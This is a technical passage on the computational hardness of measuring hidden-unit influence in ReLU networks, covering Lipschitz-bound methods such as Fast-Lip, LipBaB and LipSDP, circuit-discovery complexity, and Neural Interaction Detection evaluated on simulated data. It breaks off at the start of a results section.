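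*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the constant is easier to compute for networks with few inputs. An algorithm can compute it by listing every region in which the network is linear and taking the largest gradient. For d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units, this takes time proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial. One hidden layer of 100 units divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions, but a ten-dimensional one into as many as 19 trillion. Froese and colleagues prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can do essentially better than this listing. For networks with two or more hidden layers, approximating the constant within any constant factor was already known to be NP-hard, and they show that the running time must also grow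 steeply with the number of inputs.

These results apply to a hidden unit if we treat the layers after it as a separate network whose inputs are all the units in its layer. For a first-layer unit in the largest network that Tsang and colleagues used, the separate network has 140 inputs and 180 hidden units, with up to 2^180, or about 10^54, activation patterns. If only the hidden-unit values that real inputs can produce matter, the relevant dimension is the number of original inputs, which may be much smaller.

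The theorems concern changes to all the inputs together, whereas z concerns one unit. A short construction shows that a single unit is no easier. Let f be a ReLU network that takes the other units in the layer as inputs, and let

y = ReLU(h − 1 + ReLU(f)) − ReLU(h − 1)

If f is never positive, the two terms are always equal and h has no effect. If f reaches 0.5 for some values of the other units, raising h from 0.5 to 1 raises y from 0 to 0.5, so the gradient is 1. The unit's Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 or 1, depending on whether f is ever positive, while z is 2 in both cases. Froese and colleagues classify the question of whether f is ever positive as NP-hard, even when f has one hidden layer. Their result applies here even though a unit's value is never negative, because the difference between two units can stand in for any input of f. An algorithm that estimated the unit's constant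 within any factor would have to tell 0 from 1, and so would determine whether f is ever positive.

These are all worst-case results, and particular networks can be easy. Froese and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for input-convex networks, where the weights after the first hidden layer are non-negative, if changes are measured by the sum of absolute values. In such a network, paths from a first-layer unit to the output cannot cancel each other, so z is exact for that unit if some combination of first-layer values turns on all the later units.

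### Fast-Lip: which units can switch?

Over a small range of values, many units never change state. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this fact in Fast-Lip, a method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They bounded gradients with respect to the inputs to certify that no small change to an image could alter a classifier's decision. The same steps work for a hidden unit if the calculation starts at its layer.

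Suppose two hidden units, h and g, both lie between 1 and 2, and feed four later units:

P = ReLU(2h + g)

Q = ReLU(h + g − 5)

R = ReLU(h − g)

S = ReLU(g − h)

y = P + 4Q − 3R + 3S

The paths from h have the products 2, 4, −3 and −3, so its z is 12.

The total input to P lies between 3 and 6, and the total input to Q lies between −3 and −1. The total inputs to R and S both lie between −1 and 1.

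**Sort the units.** P is always on, Q is always off, and R and S are undecided.

The gradient of h can be split into a fixed part and a variable part. P always contributes 2 and Q contributes nothing, so the fixed part is 2. R and S each contribute −3 when on, so the variable part lies between −6 and 0.

The gradient lies between 2 − 6 = −4 and 2 + 0 = 2, so its size is at most 4.

With more layers, Fast-Lip repeats the last two steps, using a range for each partial gradient instead of a single number. It also needs the range of every later unit's input. Weng and colleagues obtain these by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If a unit's total input t runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

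u t/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u (t − l)/(u − l)

For R, the lines are t/2 and (t + 1)/2. Because both are linear in the original values, much of the cancellation carries over to the next layer. Each layer takes a similar amount of computation to running it forwards. Weng and colleagues recommend calculating the gradient ranges from the output backwards, since a network usually has far fewer outputs than inputs.

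If no range is available and every later unit is undecided, the Fast-Lip bound is the larger of the positive and negative path sums, which equals (z + |signed path sum|)/2. For h, this is 6. The Fast-Lip bound is therefore never larger than z, and it is tighter than this formula only when some units are known not to switch.

In the example, the extra information also changes the ranking:

| Bound | h | g |
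|---|---|---|
| Aggregated downstream weight, z | 12 | 11 |
| Larger of the positive and negative path sums | 6 | 11 |
| Fast-Lip, with h and g between 1 and 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Exact largest gradient in the same range | 1 | 4 |

By z, h comes slightly ahead, but g has four times the actual gradient.

In 2018, Weng and colleagues ran Fast-Lip on one processor core for networks of up to seven layers. When they measured changes to an image by the largest change to any pixel, Fast-Lip took about 0.2 seconds per image for a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer and about two minutes for a six-layer network with 2,048 units per layer. Methods based on linear programming were infeasible for networks of more than 4,000 units.

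### Branch and bound, and relaxations

Fast-Lip overestimates the gradient of h because it allows R and S to be on together, even though one requires h > g and the other requires g > h. Branch and bound finds such conflicts by dividing the range into parts. Splitting the example at h = g leaves only R on in one part and only S on in the other. The gradient is 2 − 3 = −1 in both parts, so the exact bound is 1.

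*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) turned this idea into an algorithm that can compute the exact constant. The algorithm starts with a bound much like Fast-Lip's over the whole range. It then repeatedly takes the part with the highest bound and splits it according to whether one undecided unit is on or off. After each split, it uses a linear programming solver to discard any combination of states that no input can produce, and recalculates the bound for each remaining part. When the part with the highest bound has no undecided units, that bound is the exact constant. Stopping earlier still gives a valid upper limit.

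They tested four small networks, one trained on measurements of iris flowers and three on synthetic data. With changes measured by the sum of absolute values, the results were:

| Layer sizes, input to output | First bound | Exact constant | Ratio | Time to exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.11 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 s |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 101.7 | 48.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 s |
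| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 131.7 | 19.4 | 6.8 | 56 s |

Doubling the hidden units from 45 to 90 multiplied the computation time by 18. In the largest network, most of the improvement came in the first nine seconds, when the bound fell to 33.9. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that the solver's finite precision can occasionally cause it to accept an impossible activation pattern, which may make the reported value too high.

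Jordan and Dimakis had computed exact values in 2020 with a different method, LipMIP, which writes each unit's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passes the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs. Letting the states take any value between 0 and 1 turns it into a linear program, LipLP, which runs much faster but gives only an upper bound. Enlarging the set of allowed states to make a problem easier is called a relaxation, and it can raise the maximum but never lower it.

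Semidefinite bounds relax the problem differently. When a ReLU's total input changes by Δt, its output changes by some amount Δr between 0 and Δt, and therefore

Δr (Δt − Δr) ≥ 0

A semidefinite program combines these inequalities for all the units to find the smallest constant that follows from them. The inequalities are quadratic and describe changes rather than activation patterns, so the program does not have to list the patterns. To bound the influence of a single hidden unit, one would set the changes in the other units of its layer to zero. The best-known version, LipSDP, measures changes by Euclidean length and covers all inputs rather than a chosen region.

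Jordan and Dimakis compared these methods with the exact constant on two kinds of network. One had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with each of 784 pixels allowed to change by up to 0.1. They examined the other, which had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, over a whole unit cube.

| Method | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic data | Time, synthetic data |
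|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at sampled inputs | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| LipMIP, exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of matrix norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

Fast-Lip did better than LipSDP on the digits but much worse on the synthetic data, probably because of the size of the region. In a small region many units stay in a fixed state, which Fast-Lip can use and LipSDP cannot. Over the whole cube, fewer units are fixed and Fast-Lip loses most of its advantage. A bound that covers every possible value of a hidden unit, as z provides, is closer to the whole-cube case.

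### Making the bound independent of scale

Fast-Lip and the exact methods tighten the gradient bound but do not solve the rescaling problem, because even the exact gradient depends on the unit's scale. Comparing units fairly requires a bound that includes each unit's own range.

Multiplying the gradient bound by the range of the unit's value cancels the effect of rescaling, as it does in the limit on removal. In the example, h and g both have a range of 1, so the limits from Fast-Lip stay at 4 and 7. The calculation already produces the ranges, so this correction adds almost no computation.

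Path products can provide a version of the bound that needs no data, only a limit on the inputs. If every input lies between −1 and 1, each input is assigned the number 1. Each unit in the next layer is then assigned the sum of the previous layer's numbers times the absolute weights, plus the absolute bias. Repeating this layer by layer gives each unit an upstream total p, which the unit's value cannot exceed. Replacing the unit with zero therefore changes the output by at most z × p.

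z × p equals the sum of absolute products over all paths through the unit that start from an input or a bias. As with the bounds for the inputs, rescaling any unit leaves this sum unchanged. For instance, if h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), then p is 3 and the bound is 12 × 3 = 36. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises p to 30 and lowers z to 1.2, so the bound is still 36.

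The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass over the absolute weights, but it applies both of z's simplifications twice, once before the unit and once after it. When data are available, z times the unit's largest observed value is at least as tight over those data and just as independent of scale.

### Gaps measured on trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on a function of two variables. With only two inputs, they could closely estimate the true Lipschitz constant by evaluating the gradient on a fine grid. They compared this estimate with the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values and with their own refinement, SeqLip, which searches for the worst activation pattern between each pair of neighbouring matrices.

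| Layers | Product of singular values | SeqLip | Largest gradient on the grid | Product divided by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant rose less than threefold between four and ten layers, while the product rose almost 600-fold. A ten-layer convolutional network trained on handwritten digits had a product of 4.5 million and a SeqLip value of 820,000. The largest gradient a random search found was 108. Scaman and Virmaux think 108 is probably too low, because the same kind of search found values well below the grid's in the smaller networks. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the two bounds were 36 million and 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether either was close to the true constant.

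Weng and colleagues provide indirect evidence on deeper networks. They divided a classifier's margin, the chosen class's lead over a rival, by the Fast-Lip gradient bound to certify a distance within which no change to the image could alter the decision. They then searched for the smallest change that did alter it. On handwritten digits, the changes they found were about 5 times the certified distance with two layers, 12 times with three and 49 times with four. For a seven-layer network on colour photographs, the ratio was about 270. Only part of this gap is slack in the gradient bound, because the search may have missed smaller changes and dividing the margin by a worst-case gradient is itself conservative. Certificates from the product of matrix norms were far weaker, with distances about a tenth of Fast-Lip's for the two-layer digit network.

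Jordan and Dimakis also found that as a small network trained, the estimates from the faster methods drifted further from the exact constant. In the same experiments, adding an L2 penalty on the weights increased the exact constant. Such a penalty is meant to keep weights small, so a fall in a weight-based bound during training does not necessarily mean that the network has become less sensitive.

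None of these experiments measured z, and all of them concern whole networks rather than single units. If z were too large by the same factor for every unit in a layer, the units' ranking would not change, even if that factor were a thousand. The ranking fails when the factor varies, as it does for h and g, where z is 12 times the true gradient for one unit and less than three times for the other. Measuring how much the factor varies in trained networks requires exact or nearly exact gradients for individual units, which the methods above can compute only for small networks.

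## Why every combination of units cannot be tested

Even exact gradients for every unit would not show what happens when several units change together. In the example network with units A, B and C, removing A and B together lowers the output by 2, although the effects of removing each one separately add up to 3. Only a test of the pair reveals this difference, and a network has far more combinations of units than individual units.

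### Counting the combinations

The network that Tsang and colleagues used, with layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units, has 320 hidden units.

| Units removed together | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 51,040 |
| 3 | 5,410,240 |
| 5 | 27 billion |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
| Any number | 2 × 10^96 |

Testing every pair or triple of units is feasible in a network this small. On 10,000 examples, the pairs take about 510 million runs and the triples take 54 billion. A computer that did a billion runs per second would finish the triples in under a minute, but it would need about 2 × 10^87 seconds to test every subset on a single example. In a day, it could test all the subsets of 46 units on one example, and each further unit would double the work.

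Paths are numerous too, with 16.8 million from the first layer alone, but computing z does not require listing them. The matrix product first adds up the paths from each second-layer unit to the output, then reuses those 100 sums for every first-layer unit, so 21,200 multiplications are enough. This shortcut does not work for removal effects, because whether a ReLU unit is on depends on its total input, so the effect of removing one unit can depend on which others are still present.

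Subsets of units are easy to confuse with activation patterns, partly because the network has 2^320 of each. The number of patterns makes it hard to compute a unit's largest gradient. Measuring the effects of removing units together is hard because there are so many subsets.

Tsang and colleagues set out to solve a separate problem, that of searching subsets of inputs. The 10 inputs in their simulated data form 1,013 sets of two or more, and the 30 inputs in their Higgs boson data form over a billion. They avoided the full search by building candidate sets greedily from the largest weights at each first-layer unit. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about inputs in neural networks and in simpler models, but its results do not cover subsets of hidden units.

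### How much two units interact

Let y be the output with every unit present. Write y₋ᵢ for the output with unit i removed, and y₋ᵢⱼ for the output with both i and j removed. The interaction of two units is the sum of their separate removal effects minus their joint effect:

interaction = (y − y₋ᵢ) + (y − y₋ⱼ) − (y − y₋ᵢⱼ)

At A = B = C = 1, the interaction of A and B is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Removing A lowers the output by 1 while B is present. Once B is gone, removing A lowers the later units P and Q by 2 each, which leaves the output unchanged because it is the difference between them. A and C do not interact, since their separate effects are 1 and 0.5 and removing both lowers the output by 1.5.

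All eight subsets of A, B and C fit into one formula. Let a, b and c be 1 if the corresponding unit is present and 0 if it is not. Then

y = b + 0.5c + ab

The term ab is the interaction, which adds 1 to the output only if both A and B are present. A formula of this kind for three units could have eight terms, one for each subset of the units, including the empty subset, but here only three are non-zero.

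The aggregated downstream weight limits how large an interaction can be. Rearranging the definition gives

interaction = (y − y₋ᵢ) − (y₋ⱼ − y₋ᵢⱼ)

The first bracket is the effect of removing i while j is present, and the second is the effect of removing i after j. If the units are in the same layer, removing j leaves hᵢ unchanged, so neither bracket can exceed zᵢ|hᵢ| in size. Their difference is therefore at most 2zᵢ|hᵢ|. Swapping the units gives the same limit for j, and so

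|interaction| ≤ 2 min(zᵢ|hᵢ|, zⱼ|hⱼ|)

For ReLU networks, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The negative and positive path sums that limit a unit's gradient are exactly z apart, so both brackets lie in a range of width zᵢ|hᵢ| and cannot differ by more than that. In the example, this limits the interaction to 2 for A and B and to 0.5 for A and C. No smaller multiple of this limit would hold for every network. If the output is ReLU(h + g − 1) and both units have the value 1, removing either or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the interaction is 1, which equals the limit.

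If the units are in different layers, the earlier unit's limit still holds, but the later unit's limit needs a correction because removing the earlier unit can change the later unit's value.

A researcher interested only in interactions above 0.01 can use the limit to rule out pairs. A first-layer unit whose zᵢ|hᵢ| stays below 0.01 on every example cannot interact that strongly with another unit in the layer. If this leaves 40 of the 140 units, the number of pairs to test falls from 9,730 to 780.

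Removing several units from one layer changes the output by at most the sum of their zᵢ|hᵢ|. The same limit holds for units from different layers, because they can be removed in order from the latest layer to the earliest, so that each unit still has its original value when it is removed. If the sum for 100 units is below 0.01 on an example, removing any of their 2^100 subsets changes the output on that example by less than 0.01, so the subsets don't need to be tested separately.

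The number of units a researcher can rule out depends on how loose z is. With random signs and half the later units off, as in the earlier estimate, z for a first-layer unit would be about 980 times the typical gradient. A unit would then fall below 0.01 only if its value times its typical gradient were below about 0.00001. Few units would qualify, so nearly all the pairs would remain to be tested. An L1 penalty probably reduces the problem by pushing many weights towards zero, but each additional layer makes it worse.

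The limit also does not identify pairs that cannot interact. Units in the last hidden layer contribute to the output separately, so all 190 pairs among its 20 units have an interaction of exactly zero, however large their z. Tsang and colleagues prove that inputs, similarly, can interact only if they all lead to a common hidden unit. In a fully connected network, the same requirement excludes few other pairs of hidden units, because units in earlier layers nearly always lead to common units in later layers.

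### Which searches are intractable

To explain a behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's units that reproduces the behaviour when the rest are removed. A good search method might find one without testing every subset. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether any method can do so reliably in feedforward networks. Their results for questions about given inputs include the following.

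| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can at most k units reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can fixing at most k units at a given value change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can copying the values of at most k units from a run on another input produce that run's output? | NP-complete |
| How many circuits of limited size reproduce the output? | #P-complete |
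| Do at most k units include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every removal of up to k units from a chosen set H? | coNP-complete, but feasible if H is small |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one unit that it cannot lose? | Polynomial time |
| Which units exceed a threshold on one set of inputs and stay below it on another? | Polynomial time |

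An NP-complete question is hard to answer, but a positive answer is easy to check. One run can confirm that removing five particular units changes the output. Finding five such units by trial can take up to 27 billion runs in a network of 320 units, and about 100,000 times as many in a network of 3,200. Adolfi and colleagues show that under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case, even if the network is shallow, its weights are small and the circuit has few units. A guaranteed approximation is no easier to find. For example, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest.

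Counting the circuits is #P-complete and at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. The count would be useful because a random search is more likely to succeed if good circuits are common.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder than finding one that matches on a single input. For a single input, checking a candidate takes one run, and an engineer can translate the search into a satisfiability problem in logic, for which good solvers exist. For all inputs, checking even one candidate is a hard problem, and there is probably no efficient translation of this kind. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why some published circuits match a network on test examples but fail on other inputs.

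All these results concern the worst case, and training might produce networks that are easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since poor methods could fail even on networks that are easy to search.

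Neuroscientists similarly ask which neurons an animal's behaviour depends on. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that finding the neurons vital to a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is a higher level of difficulty than NP-hard. Finding a smallest set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are deactivated is also PSPACE-hard. Their proof relies on such circuits being hard to simulate. A feedforward network runs in a single pass, so the result does not carry over to it.

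For a small set H, an experimenter can answer the question about removals by trying every subset, which takes about a million runs for 20 units. For larger sets, the experimenter can sometimes use z to avoid a search. Suppose a classifier changes its decision only if the output falls by more than 3. If the k largest values of zᵢ|hᵢ| in H add up to less than 3, removing up to k units from H cannot change the decision. If they add up to more, the test is inconclusive. The test is compatible with the hardness proof because it can confirm robustness but never refute it.

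### When removing one unit at a time misleads

The polynomial-time search in the table finds a circuit and one unit that the circuit cannot lose. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. The search lists the 320 units in any order and removes them from the top of the list. The behaviour is intact when no units are removed and gone when all of them are. The search first tests the network with the first 160 units removed. It then tests with 240 removed if the behaviour is intact, or with 80 removed if it is gone. After at most nine tests, it reaches a point where removing one more unit breaks the behaviour.

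The remaining circuit may still contain many units that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest combining the search with information from weights and gradients to favour smaller circuits. One way would be to remove units in increasing order of zᵢ|hᵢ|. A widely used circuit-finding algorithm goes through components one at a time and drops each one whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that this algorithm gives interesting results because it suits this easier problem well.

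Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show with a small example how single removals can mislead. Six components compute the following from two binary inputs, where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components are 1. The contributions of v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do those of v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂, and v₁ alone would be enough to compute it.

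A search that removes one component at a time can remove v₆ but then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output for some input. It returns five components when one would be enough. The search would have to test pairs to find that it can remove v₂ and v₃ together, or v₄ and v₅ together.

This network has only 64 subsets of units, so all of them can be tested. Sixteen reproduce the output, and five of those contain no smaller circuit that works. These five are v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Even a complete search therefore leaves five competing explanations of how the network computes x₂. Choosing v₁ because it is the smallest would only reflect a preference for short explanations.

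The example depends on the fact that adding a component to a working circuit can break it. For instance, v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, then a circuit that fails when any one component is removed will also fail when several are removed. One-at-a-time searches are then much more trustworthy, although they may still miss a smaller circuit made of different components.

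Hadad and colleagues also compare how many checks different searches take. For 320 units, the quasi-minimal search takes nine checks, while a single pass that tries to remove each unit once takes 320. Repeating that pass until no remaining unit can be removed on its own takes at most 51,360 checks.

The amount of computation each check needs depends on how much it has to prove. Comparing the circuit with the network on a list of examples is fast but does not test the inputs between them. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with shared inputs. A verification program tries to prove that their outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of each other throughout a region around each example. A similar construction covers a range of replacement values for the removed units, so they don't have to be set arbitrarily to zero.

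In tests on standard image classifiers from verification research, even tiny changes to an image could make circuits chosen from samples disagree with the network. The method's circuits come with a proof that they will not disagree with it anywhere in the region the proof covers. The need for proofs limits the method to fairly small networks, because activation patterns make verification difficult in much the same way that they make it difficult to compute a Lipschitz constant.

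### What faster methods assume

Sampling is the simplest way to avoid testing every subset. An experimenter removes random sets of units and estimates average effects. Many methods for estimating Shapley values work this way. Estimating one unit's average effect may take only a few thousand samples, but rare combinations are easy to miss. Suppose three units are redundant, so that the output changes only if all three are removed. If each sample removes a random 5% of the units, only about one sample in 8,000 removes all three.

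*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of samples by assuming that few interactions matter. It masks parts of a language model's input and records how the output changes. It treats the output as a sum of terms for different subsets of the input, like b + 0.5c + ab but with a Fourier expansion. If only a few terms are large, techniques from error-correcting codes can identify them from a small fraction of the possible masks. The method can handle more than 1,000 inputs, whereas testing triples separately would mean 166 million tests for 1,000 inputs. On three language datasets, it predicted the effects of masking more accurately than other methods.

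Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the large terms are not sparse, and that it may still need too many runs when a model is slow or expensive. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that its evaluation covers only a few datasets. For one, the human annotations used for comparison were flat lists of words, which can show that certain words matter but not that SPEX combined them correctly.

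*ProxySPEX* (2025) adds the assumption that a large interaction usually comes with interactions among its subsets, which cuts the number of runs to about a tenth. This assumption fails in the XOR example, where removing any one part flips the output. The output's Fourier expansion then has a single term, for the complete set, and no terms for smaller subsets that could help find it. ProxySPEX can also switch internal components on and off instead of inputs, and its experiments include interactions between attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words.

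Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without removals altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the values of a model's components on M inputs and uses linear regression to predict each later component from the earlier ones. An L1 penalty sets most of the regression weights to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit. With L locations in the model and d components at each, the cost is proportional to

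M L(L − 1) d² / (2√ε)

Here L(L − 1)d²/2 is the number of pairs of components at different locations, and 1/√ε reflects the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best fit. Four layers of 100 units have 60,000 such pairs. Doubling the layer width quadruples the computation but squares the number of subsets.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark with known circuits. They compared it with two versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's value.

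| Method | Average number of wrong connections | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.2 | 16 s |
| EAP | 3.6 | 34 s |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 3.0 | 49 s |

About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections. Yin and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to the best method's, but do not claim the two are statistically equivalent. CircuitLasso's speed advantage depends on how many locations a researcher includes, because the computation the regression requires grows with the square of that number.

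Since CircuitLasso relies only on observations of the model, the connections it finds can reflect correlation rather than influence. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, which probably arose because such words often appeared in the same sentences. Removing one feature could show whether it affects the other.

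Linear regression also cannot represent interactions, because in a linear model the effect of removing two units from a layer always equals the sum of their separate effects. It could show that P and Q depend on both A and B, but not that A and B interact. A non-linear version of CircuitLasso reduced the average number of wrong connections to 2.8 but took 3.7 times as long, making it slower than EAP with integrated gradients in most tests.

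## Tests on simulated data with known answers

Since nobody can test every combination, researchers rely on shortcuts such as scores computed from weights. They can check a shortcut by generating data from a chosen formula, training a network on it, and comparing the scores with the formula. The tests below all concern inputs. A formula determines which inputs matter and which interact, but not what any hidden unit should do.

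### Keeping or dropping the signs

The oldest of these tests concerns the signs of the weights. The connection weight method applies the signed path sum to inputs, so positive and negative paths can cancel, whereas Garson's algorithm takes absolute values. The NeuralNetTools documentation cites two articles for the connection weight method. In the earlier one, from 2002, Olden and Jackson combined the method with a randomisation test, which checks whether a score is larger than expected by chance.

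A 2003 article in *Ecological Modelling* compared eight ways of measuring an input's importance, using real ecological data. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that nobody knows the true importance of the variables in a real data set. They repeated the comparison on simulated data whose relationships they had defined, and measured how closely each method's ranking of the inputs matched the true one. The connection weight method had an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

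Garson's poor result in the simulation may not apply to the aggregated downstream weight z. Both methods drop the signs of the weights, but only Garson's algorithm divides by a total that cancels the weights after the hidden layer. The simulation compared complete methods, so it cannot show how much of Garson's poor result came from taking absolute values.

The answer also depends on the relationship in the data. Suppose a network computes

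ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1)

for x between −1 and 1. Both units are always on and the output is always 1, so x has no influence. The connection weight method correctly gives x a score of 0, and the sum of absolute products is 2. Now suppose the network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which equals |x|. The path products are again 1 and −1, so the connection weight method again gives a score of 0, even though x alone determines the output. Here the absolute values give the more sensible answer. Keeping the signs works well when paths are on together, as in a network that has learned a nearly linear relationship, and badly when they take turns.

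In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance in artificial neural networks*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) tested an alternative that does not use the weights. They randomised one input at a time and measured how much the network's predictions worsened. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, this method did as well as the connection weight method or better. It is more like a removal experiment than a path calculation, and it needs data.

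A low score in any of these tests may reflect errors in the network rather than in the method. A network can predict well and still have learned the wrong relationships, and an accurate description of that network will not match the formula that generated the data. Kingston and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data and found that the relationships extracted from a network were a better guide to whether it was correct than its prediction error.

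### Why interacting inputs must meet

Tsang and colleagues used z in a method called Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which looks for inputs that interact. A set of inputs interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each lack one of them. For example, in

x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

x₁ and x₂ interact, and so do x₂, x₃ and x₄ as a group of three. A group of three can interact only if every pair within it does.

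NID relies on the fact that interacting inputs must all feed into some common hidden unit. If no hidden unit depends on both x₁ and x₂, the units in the last hidden layer can be split into those that don't depend on x₁ and the rest, which don't depend on x₂. The output is a weighted sum of these units, so it equals a function without x₁ plus a function without x₂, which means the two inputs do not interact. For larger sets of inputs, the proof uses one group per input.

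The converse usually holds, but the interactions in two units can cancel exactly. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. Tsang and colleagues consider such cancellation very unlikely in a trained network.

The result alone rules out almost nothing, because hardly any weight in a trained network is exactly zero. So NID needs a measure of strength.

### The score and the choice of the minimum

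NID's score for a set of inputs at a first-layer unit is z times the smallest absolute weight connecting the unit to an input in the set.

Tsang and colleagues considered six ways to summarise the incoming weights: the maximum, the root mean square, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the minimum. They wanted a summary that is zero whenever one of the weights is zero, never falls when a weight grows, and responds less to changes in large weights than in small ones. These conditions rule out the maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean. In ten trials on each of ten simulated data sets, the minimum found the most true interactions before the first false one, of all six summaries.

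A calculation on a single unit supports the choice. Take ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and find the quadratic function that fits it best. The coefficient of x₁x₂ in this function measures the interaction. If m is the smaller of the two absolute weights and M the larger, the size of the coefficient is

(3/4) × (1 − m²/(5M²)) × m

The bracket is always between 0.8 and 1, so the coefficient is nearly proportional to m. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the coefficient is 0.36. Doubling the larger weight raises it only to 0.37, but doubling the smaller one raises it to 0.6.

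This unit has no bias, so it switches on and off in the middle of the data. If a large bias kept it on for every input, it would be linear and create no interaction, but its score would be the same.

### The ranking and the cutoff

To rank pairs, NID adds up a pair's scores over all first-layer units. This can be worked out for the earlier example network, whose units A, B and C have z values of 4, 2 and 0.5. Give these units three inputs with the following weights and no biases:

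| Unit | z | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Weight from x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The pair {1,2} scores 4 × 0.5 = 2 at A, nothing at B, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 at C, for a total of 2.1. The pair {2,3} scores 1.6 at B and 0.1 at C, for a total of 1.7. Only C connects to both x₁ and x₃, so {1,3} scores 0.1.

For larger sets, NID uses a greedy search. At each unit, it takes the two inputs with the largest weights in magnitude as a candidate set, then the top three, and so on up to the full set. Unit A yields {1,2} with a score of 2, and B yields {2,3} with 1.6. When several units yield the same set, NID adds up their scores. With 30 inputs and 140 units, the search produces at most 140 × 29 = 4,060 candidates.

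Summing scores across units can rank a true interaction among three or more inputs above its subsets, even though adding an input to a set can only lower the minimum. Suppose three units all combine the same three inputs, but each has a different weakest input. Each unit contributes a score of 1 to a different pair and 0.5 to the full set. The full set then has a total of 1.5 and ranks above every pair. Tsang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires that the score does not drop too sharply when the last input is added.

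The ranking does not show where the true interactions end, so NID finds a cutoff by training another model, a sum of small networks. This model starts with one network for each input. NID then adds a network for each set in the ranking, from the top down, until the error on held-out data stops improving. In their experiments, Tsang and colleagues stopped once this model predicted as well as the full network.

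### Results on ten functions

The main test used ten formulas with ten inputs each, and 30,000 data points per formula. A third of the points went to training, and the rest to validation and testing. One of the formulas, F5, was

1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √exp(x₄ + x₅) + |x₆ + x₇| + x₈x₉x₁₀

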